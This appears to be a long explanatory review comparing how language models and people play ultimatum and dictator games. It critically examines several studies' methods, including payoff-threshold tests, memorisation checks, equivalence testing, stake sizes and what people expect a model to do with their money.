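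"Altruistic" fits the models' offers better than their reasons, most of which concern the risk of a refusal. The models wrote that nobody knows the responder's minimum and that a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, so a bigger offer is safer. They mentioned fairness mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, recommended "keeping $1 for myself and distributing $9 to the AI model" to make a payout more likely. In the paper's revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig list this reasoning among their three main results and call it puzzling to a human observer.

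Such high offers are a puzzling precaution against refusal. A proposer who offers 90 out of 100 keeps 10, while one who offers 50 keeps 50, so the higher offer earns more on average only if responders accept it more than five times as often. Human responders almost always accept half. Offering the whole amount can't be a precaution at all, since the proposer gets nothing whether the responder accepts or refuses. Some replies also call the game "zero-sum", recommend tit-for-tat, which is a strategy for repeated games, or describe an altruistic split as a Nash equilibrium. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, used ordinary backward induction to justify offering 1 per cent.

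The 70B Llama's answers as responder further weaken the idea that its offers came from a reasoned fear of refusal. When it played for itself against another AI, the minimum share it would accept rose with the stakes, from about 2 per cent of the smallest pie to about 53 per cent of the largest on the fitted line. As proposer in the same setting, it offered nearly everything, although about half would have been enough if it had assumed that the other AI was like itself.

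*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also reports concessions made to get a deal accepted. In its multi-player bargaining game, agents built on GPT-4o earned about as much as people by making such concessions, while people kept to fairer exchanges. Araujo and Uhlig ran only the ultimatum game. Running the dictator game as well would show whether the models still make large offers when nobody can refuse them.

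### Counting the money left on the table

To measure what the proposers lost, Araujo and Uhlig compare their earnings with the most they could have earned. Let U be the pie and m the lowest offer that the responder would accept. The most a proposer can keep is M = U − m. Its earnings E are the amount it proposed to keep if the offer is at least m, and zero if the offer is lower. The forgone share is

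(M − E) / M.

The researchers set the minimum acceptable share, m, at 25 per cent of the pie for human responders. For an AI responder, they used the average minimum that the same model named in the matching setting. With a human responder, a proposer that offers 25 out of 100 therefore forgoes nothing, one that offers 50 forgoes a third of the maximum payoff, and one that offers 90 forgoes 87 per cent. A proposer that offers 24 forgoes the whole payoff because the offer is below m.

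By this measure, every model lost a large part of the possible earnings in at least some settings. The 70B Llama, playing for itself, lost more than 96 per cent against either kind of responder. That result would hold under almost any assumption about m, because a proposer who gives away 90 per cent keeps only 10.

The estimated losses of the stingy models depend much more on the assumption that people refuse any offer under 25 per cent. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, offered people about 18 per cent of a 10-dollar pie on average, and its estimated loss against people is 60 per cent, largely because of this assumption. Real responders have no such sharp cutoff. With the US students in the CORE Econ textbook, an offer of 10 per cent earns 54 per cent of the pie on average, against 60 per cent for the best offer, so it loses a tenth of the maximum, not all of it as the assumption implies.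 With the Kenyan farmers, the same offer would lose everything.

The calculation for AI responders is fragile in a different way. When GPT-5 mini advised a person who faced an AI, the loss was 96 per cent, although its advice was close to the textbook answer. On a 10-dollar pie it recommended offering about 0.7 per cent on average, and its own average minimum in that setting was about 0.8 per cent. An offer a tenth of a percentage point higher would apparently have removed almost all of the loss. The 70B Llama's one-dollar advice has the same problem, since its own minimum as an AI responder facing a person also fits a one-dollar rule. The offers should therefore be just acceptable and the loss zero, but the published loss is 50 per cent, probably because of rounding.

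DeepSeek's failure is real. It advised offering an AI about 10 per cent of any pie, but the minimum it named when facing an AI ranged from about 27 per cent of the smallest pie to 13 per cent of the largest. A copy of DeepSeek would have refused every one of these offers, so the forgone share is 100 per cent.

### Small models, missing replies and no base model

Five of the six models are small enough to run on a laptop, and two have no more than 7 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the models a company would use to negotiate in late 2026. In Gu's replication with five widely used chatbots, average offers lay between 30 and 47 per cent, and the near-zero offers and giveaways did not appear. The chatbots still gave up 25 to 63 per cent of the feasible payoff, as one would expect of any proposer who offers close to half when a smaller offer would be accepted. The effect of stakes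 on offers again varied by model, but all five chatbots named lower minimum shares as the pie grew.

Araujo and Uhlig discarded some replies, which left gaps in the data. Every model except DeepSeek had a limit of 200 tokens, and the rationale came before the numbers, so a long reply could be cut off before it reached an offer. Gemma has all 1,600 possible replies as proposer, while the 3B Llama has 1,200 as proposer and only 597 as responder. Most of the proposer totals are round hundreds, which suggests that whole settings dropped out. The 3B Llama's average offer of 67.9 per cent therefore covers only the settings that it could answer in the required form, and a fuller set of replies might well move it by several percentage points.

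The stated reasons are also weaker evidence than they look. A model that writes its rationale first may base its offer on it, or may write a plausible justification for an amount it would have named anyway. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the rationales are not proof that any coherent optimisation produced the offer. Changing the reason would be a better test, for instance by telling the model that the responder accepts anything above zero and checking whether the offer drops.

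Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training makes models too polite, but this is untested because they ran no base models. Their own results fit the idea poorly. GPT-5 mini, which also went through post-training, is the least generous of the six, and the 70B Llama is least generous when a user asks for help, the situation in which an assistant should be most polite. Gu credits post-training with the opposite effect, a narrowing of behaviour towards human norms, and suggests that it makes models act as if they were human. This explanation also lacks a comparison with a base model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers, suggests that developers may simply train their models differently.

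### What people think a model should do for them

A human average of 40 per cent describes how people divide their own money, but not how they would want a model to divide it for them. In two experiments, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) asked 2,658 people to rate every possible choice in a game over 10 pounds or dollars. The four-point scale ran from "very socially inappropriate" (scored −1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored 1). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of.

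In the dictator game, 1,153 people in Britain judged gifts made by either a human dictator or a language model to which a person had delegated the task. Both groups rated the equal split highest, but the model was rated lower than the human for every gift from 0 to 7 pounds. The gap was widest, at 0.21, for a gift of 4 pounds, and was 0.20 for the equal split. Because people rated the model lower even for the split they thought best, they seem to dislike delegation as well as stinginess.

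The instructions may have added to the effect. Participants read that the model "will receive £10", and the list of choices showed the model keeping whatever it did not give away. Someone who took this literally would have imagined a machine keeping money that a person could have had, and it is harder to justify a machine keeping £6 of the £10 than a person doing so.

In the ultimatum game, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was for the responder to reject each offer. Averaged over all the offers, their ratings did not differ significantly between a human responder and a model responding on a person's behalf. They found rejecting a low offer no more appropriate when a model had made it than when a person had. But they were more tolerant of rejecting generous offers (6 to 10 dollars) if a model had made them. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a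 model to be too generous with its user's money either.

This conclusion rests on a modest shift. People still thought it wrong to reject 8 dollars out of 10, but the rating moved from about −0.56 with a human proposer to about −0.41 with a model. A simpler explanation is that it is rude to turn down generosity from a person but not from a machine. The ratings also may not predict behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI, and high offers less often.

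Araujo and Uhlig had six models advise a person on how to split 10 dollars with another person. If the norm is to give half, most of the advice departed from it. On the fitted lines, DeepSeek recommended giving about 49 per cent, Mistral 70 per cent and the 3B Llama 85 per cent. GPT-5 mini, Gemma and the 70B Llama recommended giving 10 per cent or less.

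## Changing what a rejection pays: thresholds in twelve open models

GPT-4's Jerry turned down 2 dollars of 10 in most answers, and Mistral 7B gave almost half the total as the lowest offer it would accept. Neither result shows that a model cares how the money is split. Economists have reported since the 1980s that people refuse low offers, and a model can produce the same refusals by repeating what it has read. Under the ordinary rules, caring about the split and repeating the literature lead to the same answers, so collecting more samples doesn't help. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the payoffs until the well-known answer loses the model points.

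In August 2026, Bin Tareaf benchmarked twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the bargaining part, he changed the ultimatum game to give the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer.

### Why only offers between 30 and 40 count

A responder who counts only her own points accepts any offer above zero when a rejection gives her nothing. When a rejection gives her 40 points, she refuses offers below 40, accepts offers above 40, and is indifferent at exactly 40. A model that repeats the human pattern would not react to this change. Bin Tareaf puts the human cut-off at roughly a third of the pie, so such a model would refuse offers up to about 30 and accept the rest in both cases.

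A self-interested responder and a model with a memorised cut-off both refuse an offer of 20 and accept an offer of 45. At 35, the self-interested responder refuses and collects 40, while the model with the memorised cut-off accepts and gets 5 points less. Only offers between about 30 and 40 can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

In Bin Tareaf's first version of the test, a copy of the same model made the offers, and seven of nine responders never received one between 30 and 40. This happened because seven of the twelve models offered 47 to 51 points on average, and three offered 20 to 22. He therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50, including 30, 33, 37 and 40. Each model went through the schedule under the ordinary rules and again with 40 points for a rejection. He counts 540 games per payoff rule for one model, which suggests three passes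 through the schedule at twenty games per offer.

Which offers are informative depends on the cut-off the model is assumed to have memorised. In CORE Econ's data, most US students accepted even 10 per cent of the pie, while Kenyan farmers were evenly divided at 30 per cent. If a model had memorised 20 per cent as the human cut-off, all offers between 20 and 40 per cent would be informative.

A model could also have memorized the opposite answer. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that for famous games a model retrieves the textbook solution from its training text, while people have to work the game out with limited computing power and use shortcuts that produce the familiar departures from theory. On this view, a model should accept any positive offer in the ordinary game. If it carried that answer over to the new rules, it would take 10 points instead of 40.

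### What the twelve responders did

Bin Tareaf reports the highest offer that a model refuses, which is one step below the acceptance threshold. When a model gets 40 points for a rejection, the best value on his schedule is 37.

Only R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, reached the payoff-maximizing threshold. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted 40 and above. Its payoff consistency, the share of games in which a model gives the answer that pays more, was 0.98, against a median of 0.61 for the twelve. Most offers on the schedule are below 40, so a model that refused every offer would score about two-thirds and beat the median. Bin Tareaf therefore relies on the threshold.

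The table gives the five models for which he reports how the threshold changed, with a purely self-interested responder for comparison.

| Responder | Last offer refused when a rejection pays 0 | Last offer refused when a rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 30 |
| Self-interested responder | none | 37 |

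Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B moved in the right direction, but Bin Tareaf counts both as falling short. That fits Qwen3-14B, which accepted 37 and gave up 3 points. It is harsh on Qwen2.5-7B. By his own convention, that model went one step too far and also refused 40, which lost it no points, although it may have refused lower offers inconsistently.

Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B lowered their thresholds when rejection paid more, the opposite of the expected change. Mistral's change was a single step on the schedule and could be noise, but Qwen2.5-14B's was too large for that. Qwen2.5-14B refused 30 when refusing paid nothing and accepted 25 when refusing would have paid 40, and no consistent preference over points produces both answers.

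Three models showed no threshold under the new rules. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, so under the new rules it gave up 30 points at each offer of 10. Teo's account predicts this for a model that has retrieved "accept anything" and considered nothing else. Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.1 8B refused too seldom and too erratically for Bin Tareaf to locate a threshold. In three more models, by elimination Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the threshold did not move. Under the ordinary rules, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma refused essentially every offer on the schedule, although accepting always paid more.

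A single rejection rate doesn't show any of this. Under the new rules, a model that rejects every offer appears to respond to the 40 points, and a study that reported only averages would attribute a preference to it.

### Qwen3-32B and the points it gave up

Bin Tareaf's clearest case of a memorised boundary is Qwen3-32B, which had no threshold in the ordinary game. Once a rejection paid 40, it refused offers from 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than it would have by refusing. Averaged over the nine offers, the loss is about one point per game, so a researcher who looked only at total earnings would hardly notice it.

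In the changed game, Qwen3-32B's cut-off falls where people's is supposed to be. If the model had memorised the human cut-off, we would expect it to appear in the ordinary game, which is the one the literature describes, but the model had no cut-off there. The model might recall the textbook solution for the familiar game and the human cut-off for the unfamiliar one, but memory could then explain almost any pattern.

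A mild concern for the other player explains both halves of the result. Suppose the responder counts her own points in full and the proposer's at a weight w, and that the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, as in the ordinary game. She accepts an offer x if

x + w(100 − x) > 40.

A responder accepts 33 if w is above 7/67 (about 0.10) and refuses 30 if w is below 10/70 (about 0.14). A responder with any weight between these has the boundary that Bin Tareaf found, and accepts every offer under the ordinary rules. Giving up 3 points so that the proposer gets 63 is not obviously a mistake.

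Repeating the game with a different rejection payoff would distinguish the two accounts, which testing a single payoff cannot do. If a rejection paid 60, a responder with a weight of 0.12 would accept only offers above about 55, while a memorised cut-off would stay near 30.

### People with something to fall back on

A threshold of 40 is right for a responder who counts only her own points. People who would receive something for refusing often demand more than that amount. Knez and Camerer (1995), in *Outside Options and Social Comparison in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, had proposers divide 10 dollars with responders who would receive 2 or 4 dollars if they refused. Responders rejected around half of the offers, and the rate did not fall over five rounds. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (Kohnz, 2006), which reviews these experiments, gives the usual rate without outside options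 as about 20 per cent. Responders who would receive 4 dollars set higher minimums than those who would receive 2.

Knez and Camerer think the two sides disagreed about how much there was to divide. If the pot is 100 points and a responder gets 40 for rejecting, she may feel that only the other 60 are up for division. A fair offer would then be her own 40 plus half of the 60, or 70. The proposer thinks all 100 points are up for division and that 50 is generous. The deal fails even though both believe they are being fair.

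In an experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, which Kohnz also describes, a responder who refused received 10 and the proposer received nothing. When the proposer offered 12 and kept 8, 24 per cent of responders refused, giving up 2 to deny the proposer 8. Only 4 per cent refused an offer of 15. Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues varied both players' outside options in a larger study, *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining* (2017). Responders raised their demands gradually as their own option improved. Neither pure self-interest nor a dislike of unequal outcomes predicted their play well.

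These results limit what the benchmark can show about preferences. Its consistency score counts a refusal of 45 as an error, although many people would turn down 45 for a guaranteed 40. And because the offers stop at 50, a responder who wanted 60 would refuse every offer and look the same as a model that refuses by reflex. Bin Tareaf writes that only a threshold that exists and moves with the incentive is evidence of anything like a preference, and that one model in twelve has one. The result for R1-Distill shows that it took the 40 points into account, but not how it would weigh fairness against points, because at every offer it made the choice that maximized its points.

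### Could the calculated answer be memorised too?

The modified game itself appears in the teaching material. 1Cademy's *Impact of a Responder's Outside Option on Ultimatum Game Outcomes*, a page that follows the CORE Econ textbook, gives the same example, in which a responder guaranteed 40 per cent of the pie for refusing treats that amount as her new minimum. The exercises listed with it repeat the question with 25 and 30 dollars out of 100. R1-Distill could therefore have recalled the rule, or even the number. This weakens the result less than a memorised human cut-off would, because a model that recalls the rule still has to apply it to each offer. Still, a figure such as 37 or 58 would have been a better choice than 40 because it is harder to find in a textbook.

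Bin Tareaf also reworded the game and asked the models directly whether they recognised it. Their answers did not predict how they played. Recognition is still worth testing through the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) does this for classic psychology experiments by comparing textbook versions with versions built from invented content, and by naming the experiment in only some of the prompts. One effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, while another appeared either way. The equivalent in the ultimatum game would be to put the words "ultimatum game" in half of the prompts and see whether the threshold changes.

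Evidence from other games supports the suspicion that models often match a template. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tests models on games given as a table of payoffs. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the success rate on two-by-two games from 34 to 10 per cent. Training on freshly drawn tables, which a model cannot have memorised, produced much steadier play. The trained models gave nearly the same answers when the researchers added a constant to every payoff or multiplied them all by a constant. A model that responds to payoffs should pass this check, which would be easy to run on a responder.

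### Testing for a match with people

Bin Tareaf also asked whether the models' offers match human offers. An ordinary significance test can't show that they match, because a small or noisy sample can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a model offers 38 on average, with a confidence interval from 28 to 48. That average does not differ significantly from the human mean of 40, but the model's true average could be 12 points below that.

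An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model matches people. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. For ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, Bin Tareaf chose 5 per cent of the pie. The model passes only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between its mean and the human mean lies inside the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one showing that the model's mean is not too far below the human mean and the other that it is not too far above. The model in the example fails because its interval runs from 12 points below the human mean to 8 above.

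Only one of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-14B, matched the human average for ultimatum offers, and none did for dictator gifts. Qwen2.5-14B offered 40 every time. It also accepted 25 when a refusal would have paid 40, so matching the human average as a proposer doesn't show how a model behaves as a responder. R1-Distill, the best of the twelve at calculation, offered only 20 per cent and was among the models furthest from the human mean.

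Many human groups would also fail this test. In the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, average offers ranged from 26 to 51 per cent of the pie, well beyond a five-point margin around 40. The first ultimatum experiment would probably fail because it had only 21 proposers, which gives a wide interval. Models hardly vary from run to run, so their intervals are narrow and whether they pass depends mostly on whether their average is close to 40. Bin Tareaf accepts that missing his human figures does not make a model unlike people in general.

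The averages of some models also depend on the layout of the prompt. The altered prompts kept the same rules but, for example, set out the player's persona as a table instead of a sentence, or listed the options in a different order. Across these versions, the average ultimatum offer of Qwen3-8B varied by 48 per cent of the pie, and that of Qwen3-4B by 49. The offers of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen1.5-7B did not change. Each altered version had only two runs of fifty games, so these figures are descriptive and don't support a statistical test, but a swing of about half the pie is too large to ignore. Comparing Qwen3-8B's average offer of 22 per cent with the human 40 per cent makes little sense until someone has settled which layout to use.

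Across the benchmark's repeated games, rewording the same information shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content (the persona, the framing or the way of reasoning) did so in 56 of 111.

### How far the results reach

The threshold test includes only one reasoning-trained model, R1-Distill, which completed only part of the benchmark. R1-Distill is a small model distilled from a reasoning model, and it differs from the other eleven in more than its reasoning. Its contrast with them is consistent with the idea that working through the payoffs before answering makes a model follow them, but something else in its training could also explain the contrast. Bin Tareaf reports the result as exploratory.

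The other models are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and all of them ran on a single consumer graphics card, some in compressed form, which can change a model's answers. Bin Tareaf worked alone and checked the analysis code against his own records. He has published every run, so others can repeat the analysis. He posted his plan three hours before the first recorded run. The plan set the equivalence margins but not the criteria for calling an ultimatum threshold memorised, so hindsight could have influenced the labels in the threshold test more than the equivalence results.

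### Frontier models in a similar game

The closest test on frontier models uses a different bargain. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol trade as seller and buyer. The seller can first spend $8,000 to adapt a product, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then names a price. A seller that has adapted the product is in the position of an ultimatum responder, because the $8,000 is gone whether or not it accepts, the product is worth nothing to anyone else, and refusing the price earns nothing.

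Buyers offered almost nothing in the 864 games in which they were free to set the price. All but two offers were $0 or $1,000, and every game ended in a sale. No model seller paid to adapt the product. In an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, human sellers adapted in 41.5 per cent of pairs without a contract, and in 67.2 per cent with a contract that let the buyer either purchase at a set price or make its own offer. The models didn't adapt under that contract either.

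This is the textbook prediction, so the models could have been repeating it. To check, Yao and colleagues ran a "flip study". They drew new numbers for 32 business scenarios and chose half of the option prices so that the usual answer was wrong. Under a strict option contract, the buyer may purchase at a set price or not at all, and the usual answer is that the seller should adapt. In one flipped case, the option price was 10 and the product was worth 14 to the buyer without any changes. The buyer would purchase anyway, so adapting only added cost. All 48 sellers in cases of this type declined to adapt. Under the ordinary prices, where adapting was profitable, every seller adapted. A seller following the simple rule "adapt if the option price covers the cost" would have got the flipped cases wrong.

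The flip study guards better against models recalling memorised answers than Bin Tareaf's test does, because it uses 32 sets of numbers where he used one. But it gives weaker evidence about preferences. Its prompts told each model to maximise its side's profit, and the sellers made a yes-or-no choice about an investment, so there is no threshold to measure. When Yao and colleagues removed the profit instruction in a separate experiment, the investment choices did not change, but that experiment kept the original numbers. In a second type of flipped case, adapting would win the sale at a loss. The seller faced that choice in only nine games, all with Opus as the seller, because in the rest one side or the other declined the contract first.

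Smaller models from the same companies did worse at a related task. When Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna could name the price to a program that accepted anything from 500 dollars up, Luna lost an average of 89 thousand dollars out of a possible 137 thousand, mostly by naming prices far above the minimum, and Haiku lost 32 thousand. Telling the models in the prompt how the program would react cut these losses to 37 thousand and 5 thousand. Opus and Sol lost nothing whether or not they were told. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain contracts, also finds that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

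Capable models can still overlook their outside option when an offer arrives during a conversation. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), pairs of models bargained over a single good by exchanging messages, each with its own value or cost stated in its prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept a price that would have left it with a loss, though it could have walked away with zero. In one exchange between two copies of Sonnet 5, a safeguard in the software blocked such a trade, and both sides ended with zero.

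## Ten models as dictators and proposers at five stake sizes

Bin Tareaf tested responders by changing the payoffs after a refusal. Polachek and colleagues tested proposers instead, by having ten models divide the same sums in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Their instructions and most of their stakes came from an experiment in Indian villages, where some people had played for about a year's income.

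### The village experiment

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested whether people still reject unfair offers when doing so costs them a lot of money. They ran the ultimatum game with 916 people in northeast India, where wages were low enough for a research budget to cover very large stakes. The amounts to split were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, worth about $0.41 to $410 at the time, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages.

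To see people refuse unfair offers, an experimenter needs proposers who make some, and proposers seldom do. The instructions therefore spelled out the selfish solution and recommended it to the proposers. The advice worked. Almost all offers were under 30 per cent, according to the summary by Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*

The average offer fell from 24 per cent of the smallest stake to 12 per cent of the largest, but rose in rupees from about 5 to about 2,400. Responders were less likely to refuse a given share when the stakes were high. According to a blog outline of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders refused one of 24 offers when the stake was 20,000 rupees, but more than a quarter of offers when it was 2,000 rupees, about a month's income.

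### The same instructions for models

Polachek and colleagues tested only proposers and dictators, so their study has no refusals to compare with the villagers'. Between February 2025 and January 2026 they queried four models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1), two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro), two from Anthropic (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5), DeepSeek-R1, and Kimi K1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. However, their list of the model identifiers used in the program's requests has GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.1, so the results reported for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 probably belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

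Each model played both games at two levels of wealth and five stakes, the four used with the villagers and a new one of 200,000 rupees. With 150 queries for each of the twenty combinations, each model received 3,000 queries. A second version of the ultimatum prompt added another 1,500.

The prompt began with an instruction to respond "as if you are human" and a statement that the model had either 0 or 493 rupees in wealth. The village instructions followed, including the advice to offer the minimum. The prompt ended with an instruction to reply with only a number. GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to do this, and at the 2,000-rupee stake more than a third of its replies were unusable.

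For the dictator game, Polachek and colleagues changed as little as they could. They called the other player the "receiver", removed the part about accepting and rejecting, and shortened the advice to say that giving the minimum leaves the player with the most money.

### Offering more when the other player can refuse

The study tests strategic sense by checking whether a model offers more as a proposer than it gives as a dictator. People clearly do so when they play for money. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) reports that in the five-dollar games Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran in 1994, 65 per cent of proposers offered half or more, while only 21 per cent of dictators gave that much.

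The table gives each model's average over the five stakes, as a percentage of the pie.

| Model, as named by Polachek and colleagues | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1 | 24.9 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 |
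| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 |

Five models offered more as proposers, when the other player could refuse, than they gave as dictators, and five offered less. The split was nearly as clear at each stake size. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually offered more than it gave, but did the reverse at 200,000 rupees. Sonnet 4.5 usually gave more than it offered, but at 2,000 rupees it gave 20 per cent and offered 40. Gemini 1.5 Pro also usually gave more, but at 20 rupees it offered more by less than half a percentage point.

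Polachek and colleagues conclude that half of the models don't understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game. GPT-4's offers seem to support this. As dictator it gave 48 to 50 per cent at every stake, against the prompt's advice, but in the ultimatum game, where the responder could reject the offer, it offered only 17 to 32 per cent. However, the two prompts differ in more than the right to refuse. The ultimatum prompt argues over several sentences that the responder should accept anything, which plays down the risk of rejection that the test depends on, while the dictator prompt only recommends giving little. The longer argument may have influenced GPT-4 more, or GPT-4 may have treated the ultimatum prompt as a game theory problem and the dictator prompt as a question about sharing. Running both games without the advice would show how much of the gap comes from it.

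It is also unclear how people would do on this version of the test, because Andersen and colleagues ran no dictator game. The closest human data come from Novakova and Flegr, who gave 524 Czech biology students a questionnaire with the same five numbers as stakes, in Czech crowns. The students' average dictator gift was 28 per cent of the smallest stake and 23 per cent of the largest, and their average ultimatum offer fell from 46 to 37 per cent. The gap between the games was 14 to 18 percentage points at every stake, close to the gaps of Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the students' instructions did not advise them to be selfish. Each student also answered for both games on one sheet, which makes the difference between the games hard to miss, while the models saw one game at a time.

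The students, like the models, played for imaginary money, which can shrink the gap between what people give as dictators and what they offer as proposers. In an online experiment, *Economic Games on the Internet*, people with nothing at stake gave 43.8 per cent and offered 46.1 per cent, a gap of about 2 points. With a dollar at stake, they gave 33.2 per cent and offered 49.7 per cent, a gap of about 16 points. A model that gives and offers about the same could therefore be behaving much like the unpaid people. Imaginary money does not explain why GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 gave over 25 points more than they offered.

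### DeepSeek-R1 and the one-rupee offer

DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the self-interested player of textbook game theory. As a dictator, it gave nothing in almost every reply. As a proposer, its most common offer was one rupee at every stake size, though it sometimes offered far more. At 20,000 rupees, the average and spread of its offers are consistent with about nine in ten replies offering almost nothing and the rest offering roughly 30 per cent.

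The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues print two samples, both for a pie of 20 rupees. In the first, the model works out that one rupee is the rational offer, writes that people often reject offers below 20 per cent, considers 4, 5 and 6 rupees, and settles on 5. The second sample is much longer. In it, the model writes that the instructions are "nudging me towards offering 1", that the user has asked for a human answer, and that people usually offer 30 to 40 per cent. It considers 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees several times and again settles on 5.

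In these samples, the model takes the risk of refusal into account, but these offers are not typical. Its average offer from the 20-rupee pie was about 1.3 rupees, so an offer of 5 must have been uncommon. Much of the deliberation is about what the user wants. The prompt asks the model to answer as a human would but then recommends an answer unlike a human's, and in the second sample the model mostly tries to decide whether to follow the request or the recommendation.

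The other models had no room to write any reasoning in their replies. Polachek and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1 the only one of the ten that reasons before answering, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also do so by default, with the reasoning mostly hidden from the user. All three offered more as proposers than as dictators. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had to give a number immediately, did the reverse. GPT-3.5 Turbo also answers immediately and passed the test, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning before it gives a number would be an easy way to check whether it fails only because it has to answer immediately.

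### Above or below the villagers

The next table gives the average offers in the ultimatum game, again as percentages of the pie.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | none |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
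| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Polachek and colleagues give different counts of the models that offer more than people do. According to the abstract, four always do, two never do and four vary with the stake. The summary table lists five models as higher on average, the conclusion lists a slightly different five, and the results section lists seven. The figures by stake support the abstract. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than the villagers at all four stakes that both groups played, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less at all four.

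The count of seven can't be right for these offers, because it includes Kimi K1.5, which offered 6 per cent on average at the four shared stakes. The count does fit the other version of the ultimatum prompt, which adds a request for a human answer. On the fitted lines for that version, the same seven models offer 30 per cent or more and the other three offer about 20 per cent or less. The results section may have mixed up the two versions.

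For GPT-4 and Opus 4.1, the comparison with people is borderline and depends on how the offers are averaged. Polachek and colleagues compare each model with a human average of 19 per cent, and call GPT-4 similar to people (23 per cent) and Opus 4.1 the same (20 per cent). But 201 of the 458 human proposers played for the smallest pie, where offers were highest, while the models played equally often at every stake. Weighting the four stakes equally for people too lowers the human average to 17 per cent, a little below both models.

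The villagers are also an unusually stingy benchmark, because their instructions had led them to make low offers. The four models that were "more generous than humans" offered between 34 and 45 per cent, about what people offer without such advice. Offering that much in the villages would have cost proposers money. Responders accepted 23 of the 24 offers at 20,000 rupees, which left proposers with roughly 84 per cent of the pie on average. GPT-5.1's offer at that stake would have left it with at most 58 per cent.

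### Larger stakes

In theory, a larger pie could raise or lower the share a proposer offers. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, a proposer with more to lose may offer a larger share to be safe, but a responder with more to lose is less willing to refuse, which lets the proposer offer a smaller one.

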